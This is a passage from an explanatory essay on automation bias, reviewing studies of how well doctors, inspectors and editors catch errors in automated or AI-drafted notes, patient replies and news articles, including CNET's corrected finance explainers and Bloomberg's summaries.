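Some mistakes by AI scribes are hard to overlook. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe used by cardiologists in Dutch that turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Omissions are harder to notice. If a patient mentions weight loss and the draft leaves it out, the doctor has to remember the remark to notice the omission.

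*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that automation bias makes this worse, because a clinician who relies on the draft may not think about what else the patient said. That is plausible and fits the low catch rate for missing words in the dictated notes, but it is not a measurement of how many omissions clinicians miss in AI drafts.

Clinicians restore some of what the drafts omit. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. The clinicians said they often added symptoms the patient had denied, which can be important for ruling out a disease. Some now describe aloud what a patient is pointing at so that the system can record it. These accounts show that a person who was in the room can catch omissions, but the clinicians could describe only the ones they had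 noticed.

Even counting omissions is difficult. Every word missing from a dictated note was an error, but a consultation note is supposed to leave out most of the conversation, so someone has to decide what belonged in it. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, but only 23% in their own. They think different standards of review could explain the gap. Still, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions by all six products it compared.

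Sometimes the clinician never had the missing information. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes on simulated consultations with 20 interpreter errors, half of them in translating the patient's words. One scribe carried eight of those ten errors into its notes, and the other carried all ten. If an interpreter leaves out a patient's remark about hearing loss, a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't notice that it's missing from the note, because the doctor and the scribe both relied on the same faulty translation.

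AI checkers have trouble with omissions too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the study by Fox and colleagues, found that language models did better when they checked the note for each fact on a list instead of searching generally for gaps. This method still failed when the missing fact appeared in another form elsewhere in the note.

### Six doctors and one invented procedure

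*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what doctors catch. In this Seoul study, six doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases from the patients' records, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds when writing to 32 seconds when editing.

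The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a statement that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced doctor left it in. That is a catch rate of 83%, but for a single error, so it is weak evidence of how doctors would handle other fabrications. The doctors had also written their own notes on the same case shortly before, which would have made the fabrication easier to spot than in ordinary work.

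Three other doctors, who did not know which version they were reading, rated the edited notes as more concise than the raw drafts but slightly less complete and less correct. The difference in correctness was only 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and the raters agreed poorly on that measure. This is weak evidence that the editing did harm, but it doesn't support assuming that a doctor's edits always make a draft more accurate.

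The audit also found six omissions. Of the 36 relevant notes that doctors had written without AI, 21 lacked the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing details were unimportant. That may be right, but doctors can also overlook the same important detail, and in the other 15 notes a doctor had thought the item worth recording. Song and colleagues checked whether the doctors deleted the invented procedure from the AI drafts, but do not report whether the doctors added the six missing items.

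## Laboratory tests of automation complacency and of a second monitor

Doctors removed only 29% of the errors that transcriptionists had left in dictated notes, but we can't tell from the notes how many of the rest they missed through inattention and how many because the errors were hard to spot. Psychologists can separate the two causes in a laboratory by deciding in advance which failures a machine will make, then having some people do a task with the machine and others do it without. Both groups face the same events, so if the people with the machine miss more of them, difficulty alone can't explain the difference.

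### Complacency in a flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability was constant for some people, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one.

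Some people with the constant system used one that was consistently poor, so the comparison suggests that steady performance, and not only good performance, makes people check less. An editor might also check less when a model's drafts always look equally polished, even if some contain many more errors than others.

Workload also affected how well people caught failures. When they had only to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore seems to reflect how busy people divide their attention, taking time from the task that appears to need it least, more than a general loss of interest. An editor may check an AI draft well with a free hour and no other drafts, but less well with six drafts and a deadline.

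Linda Skitka's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago compared people with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target, followed its position on a map and watched several gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

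Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, although the gauges or map in front of them showed that the directions were wrong. They did not overestimate the aid's reliability, since on average they thought it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

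The students with the aid still did better overall. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. The 6.0 was calculated by subtraction from the other figures.

| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave wrong directions | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
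| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped the students catch about 11 events they would otherwise have missed, but led them to miss about six they would otherwise have caught. It is worth using if all events matter equally, but not if it tends to fail on the most dangerous ones.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. They reported this feeling afterwards, however, so some may have been trying to explain their mistakes.

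### Two people watching the same machine

Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the display and worked through 75 multiplication problems. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong directions. The pairs did no better than the individuals on either measure. Skitka and three colleagues later published this study in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

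If one person misses 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of 6), two people who miss events independently and speak up about those they notice would together miss less than 10%. The multiplication problems may explain part of the shortfall, since Parasuraman and colleagues had found that people monitor badly when they have other work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against adding a second person who has nothing else to do, though few newspapers could afford one.

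Pairs may also do badly because of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they do it in a group. The effect is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is good at the task, and when the partners' work overlaps. A second editor rereading a respected colleague's work often works under these conditions.

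In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Cymek of the Technische Universität Berlin tested whether loafing explains the failure of pairs. People monitored an automated process, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. When partners expected only the team's result to count, they each cross-checked the automation less often and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' findings, these pairs did no better than individuals. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance did about as well as people working alone, and the pairs then had an advantage.

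A 25% drop in effort would not normally cancel the benefit of a partner. Suppose a person working alone finds 60% of the failures and each partner in a pair finds only 45%. If the partners' misses were independent, the pair would find about 70% (1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70). Loafing by itself would remove the whole advantage only if people working alone found about 89% of the failures. Otherwise, either the partners overlooked many of the same failures or the experiments were too small to detect a modest advantage.

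### Checking after someone else

Partners in these experiments worked at the same time, whereas editors usually work one after another. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the few experiments on checking in sequence. In the one closest to editing, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), people looked for errors in a document. The second checker spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked the document, but not when the first checker was less reliable.

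Cymek and Dietrich Manzey found something similar in 2022 with a simulated chemical plant. Second inspectors checked much less when they could see the verdicts of a highly reliable first inspector, but not when those verdicts were hidden. The pairs still found more faulty products than people working alone.

Second inspectors did better in Cymek's 2024 experiments. People searched 320 images for a hidden letter E, a task designed to resemble reading mammograms. In one experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks showed every target in the first 240 images and none of the nine in the last 80. Of those nine, people working alone found an average of 3.21 and second inspectors found 3.05, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The combined findings of first and second inspectors covered 6.06 of the nine, or 67%,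 slightly more than the 63% that Cymek calculated for two people working independently.

In this study, pairs did find more targets than individuals. Cymek suggests that the inspectors kept up their effort because they had no other tasks to attend to. The search was also hard enough that people working alone found only about a third of the targets, which left many for a partner to find. People who miss things because they search hurriedly will often miss different things, whereas editors who all lack the recording of an interview will miss the same misquotation. The pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 4.28 compared with 1.58 for individuals. In a newsroom, each false alarm would be a query about a correct sentence.

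### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Replacing the first inspector with a machine brings the experiment closer to the approval of AI drafts. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Half the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks around the defects it had found. The researchers had scripted the robot's findings so that it marked all 72 defects in the first 240 images but missed five of the 24 in the last 80.

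Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects (85%), compared with 3.30 (66%) for students working after the robot. The evidence is modest because it rests on only five defects and the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a test that did not assume its direction.

The two groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered about the same area of it, and said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues think that students who followed the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. They cite an earlier experiment in which people using an automated assistant called up the information that would have revealed its error, but did not notice the error or remember what they had seen. Researchers have also seen experienced airline pilots look at a display without realising that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. If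 editors do the same, a newsroom can't tell from the time they spend on a draft whether they have checked it properly.

The robot was still useful. Students working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects, so they would have missed roughly 19. When the robot had already marked 91 defects, students found 3.3 of the remaining five, so they would have missed fewer than two, provided they left the correct marks in place.

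### Why people miss rare errors

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, even if no machine is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with people searching images for targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have since found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, and that drivers are less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare.

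The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap.

One explanation is that people's minds wander when they rarely find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of misses when targets were rare (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Another possibility is that people start to answer "nothing there" too soon after giving that answer correctly dozens of times.

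A second person may not help much with this problem either. Wolfe and colleagues later tested seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, and one of them, having two people search together, did not increase detection. Cymek's inspectors did find more in pairs, but they searched separately.

Rarity may have contributed to the doctors' low catch rate for dictated notes, because the transcriptionists had already removed most of the errors.

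### How a better model can lower the catch rate

When a drafting model improves, its errors become rarer and editors have more reason to trust it. Both changes could lower the share of errors that editors catch. But fewer errors may still reach readers, because there were fewer in the drafts to begin with. The figures below are invented:

| Drafting model | Errors in 100 drafts | Editor's catch rate | Escaped errors |
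|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| Much better model | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| Slightly better model | 120 | 40% | 72 |

The much better model halves the number of errors that reach readers, even though the editor now misses 60% of errors instead of 30%. Because the editor's miss rate has doubled, a new model must make fewer than half as many errors as the old one for readers to benefit. The slightly better model makes more than half as many, so it leaves readers worse off. If a model made fewer than 60 errors in 100 drafts, readers would be better off than before even if the editor caught nothing.

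A falling catch rate is therefore not enough reason to reject a better model. The circuit-board inspectors did better overall with a robot, even though it made them less attentive. But the newsroom should not keep assuming that its editor catches 70% of errors, especially if the remaining errors are serious. If a model stops misspelling names but still occasionally invents an accusation against a real person, it has become more accurate, but its editor may have become less likely to notice the accusation.

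### Medical professionals given wrong AI advice

Most people in these experiments were students or members of the public, who may be easier to mislead than professionals. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

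Experience reduced the effect but did not come close to eliminating it. After the first ten suggestions, 30% were wrong, so the radiologists had many chances to become suspicious. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated diagnostic study, in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without advice. Correct advice made them much more accurate, so the overall effect of such a system depends heavily on how often it is wrong.

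The radiologists saw a suggested category, not an argument written by a language model. Fluent prose might be more persuasive, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether generative models make automation bias more likely. Some evidence suggests that written explanations can mislead. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a finding by Umerenkov and colleagues that a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

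In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, doctors made better diagnoses when they used a language model for a first or second opinion than when they used conventional resources. But doctors using the model did not clearly outperform the model alone. They would have done so if they had corrected its mistakes and kept its correct answers. They may have caught few of the mistakes, or offset their corrections by overruling correct answers. The trial may also have been too small to show a slight advantage.

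*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, published in 2025, found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased answers from the models greatly reduced the benefit. This suggests that the doctors who gain most from a model may also be the most vulnerable to its mistakes, because they know too little about the disease to recognise a bad answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while the doctor was questioning the patient, and also found signs of overreliance.

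### Do the results apply to editors?

Watching gauges and searching images are quite different from editing prose, so catch rates from these experiments can't be applied directly to a newsroom. But the experiments may understate the problem, because an editor's checks can be harder. Skitka's students could check the aid by looking at another part of the screen, and they still followed most of its wrong directions. An editor may have to find a court judgment or telephone a witness. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.

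Editors also have reasons to be more careful than students in a laboratory. They can lose their jobs or reputations over a serious mistake, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Some editors may already distrust AI. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites German experiments in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. But an editor who dislikes a draft's style won't necessarily check its facts.

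Players of the airport-screening game were sensitive to how often each particular item appeared, so rarity may matter in editing too, even though editors nearly always find something to change. An editor who fixes a dozen clumsy sentences in every AI draft may see an invented quotation only once a year. Correcting the style may even give that editor a false impression of having checked the draft thoroughly.

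None of these experiments tested professional editors. Conte and Jacobs did use a document, and their result is good reason to think that people check text less carefully after a reliable colleague. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* measured how much people edited AI-assisted scientific writing, but, as with the AI-drafted medical notes in California, the amount of editing doesn't reliably indicate how many errors were caught. Editors therefore probably become less attentive as AI drafts improve, but these studies don't show by how much. Researchers have run a closer test with doctors who approve AI-drafted replies to patients.

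## Doctors approving AI-drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors edit AI-drafted replies to patients, and on average the doctors missed the error in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Their task was closer to editing than watching gauges or inspecting circuit boards is, because they were checking prose in their own field. Clinicians in pilot programs at working clinics ignore or rewrite most drafts, which seems more reassuring, but those programs measured how much clinicians edited, not how many errors they caught.

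### From the patient's message to the reply

Most American health systems let patients message their doctors through a portal, a secure website linked to the medical record. These messages increased by 153% between 2020 and 2025 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*), and health systems have turned to language models to help answer them.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 pilot at Stanford. One model classified each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model then drafted a reply from the message, the last clinic note and details such as the patient's age and allergies. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and clicked either "start with draft" or "start blank reply". Clinicians who started with the draft could change as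 much or as little of it as they liked.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at the University of California, San Diego. The software added a default line telling patients that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. Because the line appears by default, it doesn't prove that the doctor changed anything or read the draft carefully.

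The clinician's review is usually the only one a draft gets before it reaches the patient. But the clinician can see the patient's message on the screen and open the medical record, which is better access to the sources than a doctor has when approving an AI scribe's note without the recording.

### Four faulty drafts

The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment worked at 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains that each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained known errors. The researchers then checked whether the doctors had removed the errors before "sending" the replies to the fictitious patients.

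Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

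At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors caught about 33% of the errors, a rate similar to that of the medical peer reviewers who looked for planted errors in papers.

Lack of access to sources can't explain all of these misses. A doctor might need to look up the current vaccination guidance, and doctors who had all learned the old guidance could all make the same mistake. But the signs of ketoacidosis were in the message the doctors were answering. The draft was dangerous because it left out the urgent diagnosis, and a doctor who checked only whether its advice on stomach viruses was sound could have approved it.

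A second doctor would have helped only somewhat. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, two of them chosen at random will both miss it 41% of the time (13/20 × 12/19). For the ketoacidosis, the figure is 55%. These figures assume that the second doctor starts from the original draft and doesn't know what the first one decided. Few clinics could afford to have two doctors read every reply.

Nineteen of the 20 doctors found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them, 16 said they reduced mental workload and 15 considered them safe to use. Only one doctor had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a patient a faulty reply. Their opinion had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of the known errors. But doctors can judge safety only from the errors they notice, so their confidence is poor evidence that they catch them all.

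### Was it automation complacency?

Biro and colleagues argue that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They also suggest that the doctors may have looked for confirmation of what they already thought, failed to consider other diagnoses once the draft offered a plausible one, or been overworked.

The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies or checked drafts written by a colleague. If 15 of 20 doctors would also have overlooked the ketoacidosis when answering unaided, the AI draft would have made no difference. If only two would have overlooked it, the draft would account for most of the misses. Skitka could attribute misses in the flight simulator to the automated aid because students without it missed only 3% of the same events.

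A comparison group of doctors writing their own replies would show whether a draft leads people to overlook a diagnosis. It would not show how well doctors notice a misspelled drug name, since there would be no misspelling to find unless they made it themselves. To measure that, a second group would have to check the same drafts believing a colleague wrote them. If this group missed just as many errors as doctors who knew the drafts were AI-written, the cause would be the difficulty of checking anyone's draft rather than a particular trust in machines.

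The study's other limitations make the catch rate less certain but don't prevent a causal explanation in the same way. With 20 doctors, the miss rate for a single error has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The study used only four errors, which is a bigger problem because another four might have been much easier or harder to find. The doctors also knew that no real child was ill, which may have made them less careful, though being in a study may have made them more careful.

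The experiment also tested only one stage of review. A pharmacist or patient might notice a misspelled drug name later, but a parent wrongly told that a child has a stomach bug has little reason to doubt it. The results are good evidence that a doctor's approval doesn't reliably stop even dangerous errors, though they only weakly support any exact catch rate.

### How clinicians use drafts at work

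Clinicians have been much less willing to accept drafts in live use. On average, clinicians at Stanford started with the draft in 20% of replies when one was available. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians at UCHealth in Colorado used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a 19.4% usage rate among 75 staff at a New York health system.

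These percentages understate how often clinicians found a draft acceptable when they needed one. The New York system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Clinicians may also leave a good draft unused because typing "yes, that's fine" is faster than reading the draft.

The Colorado clinicians were also more sceptical than the doctors in the simulation. Only 28% of the 43 physicians and other senior clinicians surveyed thought the drafts carried minimal risk of incorrect information, and 12% said the drafts rarely needed significant edits. Two-thirds of the 12 nurses saw minimal risk, perhaps because the messages they received were simpler.

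Some of the edits clearly showed doctors thinking about the patient's problem, not just polishing the draft. One of the San Diego drafts told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the opening sentence and explained that an X-ray would probably show little without an injury, so an examination should come first. Another draft offered to prescribe a new dose of a drug, but the doctor questioned whether the dose was too strong.

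Low use also limits the harm that faulty drafts can do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which about 7% of drafts for hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would include about 70 dangerous ones. If clinicians used a random 20% of the drafts, they would start from about 14 of those. If they then missed two-thirds of the errors, as in the simulation, about nine would reach patients.

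That figure combines results from different settings, and the live pilots in the review all used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. But the calculation shows how better drafts could put more patients at risk. If a better model made only 30 dangerous errors in 1,000 drafts, and clinicians used 60% of its drafts because they were so good, 12 dangerous replies would reach patients instead of nine at the same catch rate.

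Clinicians are probably selective about which drafts they discard. In a small study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians' decisions to use drafts correlated strongly with automated measures of text quality. But a fluent draft that matches the expected wording can score well on such measures even if it contains a serious mistake.

### Longer reading and little time saved

In San Diego, access to drafts increased the time doctors spent reading before they started a reply by an estimated 21.8%. Their writing time did not change significantly, and their replies were 17.9% longer. For the doctors who received the drafts first, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. Five extra seconds would not be enough to check a 100-word draft thoroughly. But doctors may have ignored many drafts, and those who started with one could keep checking it while they edited.

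In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies from 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in Groningen, comparing replies that started from an AI draft with those that did not. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of the replies, but more than half of those replies matched the draft by less than 10%. The table gives median times, so the reading and writing times do not add up to the totals.

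| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank reply | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Started with the draft, under 10% match | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Started with the draft, at least 10% match | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Using the draft reduced writing time but added reading time, so the total time was about the same. The 10% threshold is rough, since replies below it typically had a 58% overlap with the draft on a second measure of shared words. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, and may have chosen messages that were easier to answer.

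Other studies found different effects on time. The New York staff's turnaround time was 6.8% shorter with drafts, while Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, reports no drop in clinicians' after-hours work. At Stanford, replies took no less time, but clinicians' average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. That is a benefit if the draft saves them the effort of finding polite words, but they may catch fewer errors if they put less effort into working out what is wrong with the patient.

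### The Dartmouth estimate of editing

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dartmouth, suggests that a draft can take more work to edit than it saves. The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages and the replies that clinicians had written to them. They used most of these to train models and a few hundred messages to test them. They then compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and counted the changes needed to turn the draft into that reply. No clinician edited a draft for a live patient, because the hospital system did not allow it.

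Their score for each draft combines three counts:

edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

M is the amount of matching content, A is the amount the clinician would have to add, and D is the amount the clinician would have to delete. Suppose a model drafts ten sentences, the clinician wants to send five, and two match. The clinician must delete eight and add three, so the score is 4/15, or 27%. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26%. About 20% of its draft content matched the clinician's reply, and its drafts covered 43% of what the clinician wanted to include.

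Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this score as a 26% reduction in editing, relative to a clinician who deletes the entire draft and writes a new reply. In the example, that would take 15 changes, and the two matching sentences reduce the number to 11. A clinician who clicked "start blank reply" would only have to write five sentences. The draft could still save time, because deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, but the clinician has to read the draft first.

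Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own. This goes further than the evidence, because the researchers have left measuring the time to future work, though it may well be true of long, poor drafts.

When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 24%. Competent clinicians answer the same message differently, so most of the estimated editing can't be attributed to mistakes by the models.

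But some differences could matter a great deal. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in only 2%. When a 32-year-old woman reported constant nausea, a model suggested a change of diet, while the clinician asked whether she could be pregnant. The estimate assumes that a clinician who saw the draft would still think of that question and add it, but the ketoacidosis draft suggests that many would not.

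### Why editing is not catching

An editing rate is the share of drafts, or of words, that people change, whether or not the changes remove errors. Suppose ten of 100 drafts contain an error. A doctor who edits 90 drafts, rewriting the greeting in each but correcting only two of the errors, has an editing rate of 90% and a catch rate of 20%. Another doctor who edits only the ten faulty drafts and corrects them all has an editing rate of 10% and a catch rate of 100%.

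In the study by Biro and colleagues, 20 doctors reviewed 80 faulty drafts between them. They sent between 28 and 36 unchanged and edited the other 44 to 52, but they corrected only about 27 errors. So roughly 40 to 50% of the faulty drafts they edited still contained the error when they were sent.

Much editing has little to do with medical errors. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling changes took the most time overall because they were frequent. A health system that tracked only total editing time could mistake time spent on scheduling for careful medical review.

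Even a change to a draft's medical content doesn't always correct an error. In an example from Groningen, the draft advised a patient to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample, and the doctor changed this to four weeks. The doctor may have been correcting a mistake or just being cautious. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude from the wide variation in the amount of editing that clinicians used the drafts safely, but they didn't count the errors in the drafts or the replies, so their results can't support that conclusion.

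Less editing doesn't prove that drafts are better either. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared AI-written and doctor-written summaries of 100 hospital stays. Doctors changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the human text, which the researchers took as a sign that the AI summaries were better. But senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. The junior doctors who edited them may have been less thorough because the text was already polished.

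A clinic could measure its catch rate by having another clinician mark the errors in a sample of drafts, including unused ones, and then checking which errors remained in the sent replies. The Groningen researchers had both the drafts and the sent replies, but they compared only their wording.

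## Newsrooms that publish AI-drafted articles

Newsrooms that publish AI-drafted articles usually promise that a person reviews each one first. None of them seems to have published what share of errors that review catches. The evidence comes mostly from audits of published articles and from mistakes that became public. In several of those public mistakes, nobody had done the review that the newsroom's own rules required.

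### CNET's 77 finance explainers

The Associated Press had been publishing automated stories for nearly a decade, according to CBS News, when the technology site CNET began its own test in November 2022. CNET's personal finance team used an AI engine built in-house to help write basic explainers. By January 2023 the team had published 77 of them, about 1% of the site's output in that period.

Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, said that editors produced an outline, the AI engine wrote a draft, and editors then expanded and edited it (quoted in Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). B&T reported that she also promised that an editor with expertise in the topic would review and fact-check every article before publication.

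One article nevertheless suggested that a $10,000 deposit paying 3% a year would earn $10,300 in the first year, when it would earn $300. After outsiders pointed out errors in that story, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41, or 53% (Roush, 2023, *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories*). Guglielmo said a small number needed substantial correction, while others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording.

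If an editor reviewed the article as promised, that editor missed an error that a calculator would have exposed, since 3% of $10,000 is $300. Copy editors miss many errors because they don't have access to sources such as recordings or witnesses, but they didn't need any to catch this one.

But the audit doesn't show that the AI stories were worse than the rest of CNET's output. The newspapers in Maier's study corrected only about 2% of their flawed stories, mostly because nobody told them about the errors. CNET's staff went looking for errors, and the same search might have found many in articles written by people. The 41 corrections may also include mistakes that editors introduced while expanding the drafts. CNET didn't report how many errors the editors had already removed, so we can't calculate their catch rate from the audit.

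CNET paused the AI tool. The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023) reports that CNET's June 2023 policy ruled out stories produced entirely by AI, though the site was still exploring AI for outlines and explanatory material.

### Bloomberg's summaries

In January 2025 the financial news company Bloomberg began adding AI-written summaries to its articles. By 29 March it had corrected at least three dozen of the summaries, according to *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its summary gave the wrong time for a broader set of tariffs. The Washington Times (2025) reported that another summary wrongly said the United Steelworkers union opposed a steel mill owner's plans.

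A summary should be one of the easiest AI texts to check, because the source article is on the same page. Bloomberg said its journalists had full control over whether a summary appeared, both before and after publication. They could therefore stop a bad summary, but they may not have compared each one with its article before readers saw it.

Bloomberg also said that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards. It doesn't seem to have published the total number, so we can only estimate what share it corrected. If the three dozen corrected summaries were the entire failing 1%, there would have been only about 3,600 summaries in almost three months. But Bloomberg publishes thousands of articles a day, according to a statement quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. If just 1,000 articles a day had a summary, there would have been about 70,000 by late March. Bloomberg would then have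 corrected about 0.05% of them, while 1%, or about 700, would have failed its standards. Journalists could have removed most of those 700 before publication, or hundreds of substandard summaries could have stayed online.

### An audit of 1,528 American newspapers

CNET and Bloomberg told readers about their corrections, but many newspapers don't tell readers that they use AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, by Jenna Russell and colleagues, covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The researchers ran each article through Pangram, a commercial program that divides a text into segments and estimates whether a person or an AI wrote each one. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, for a total of 9.1%.

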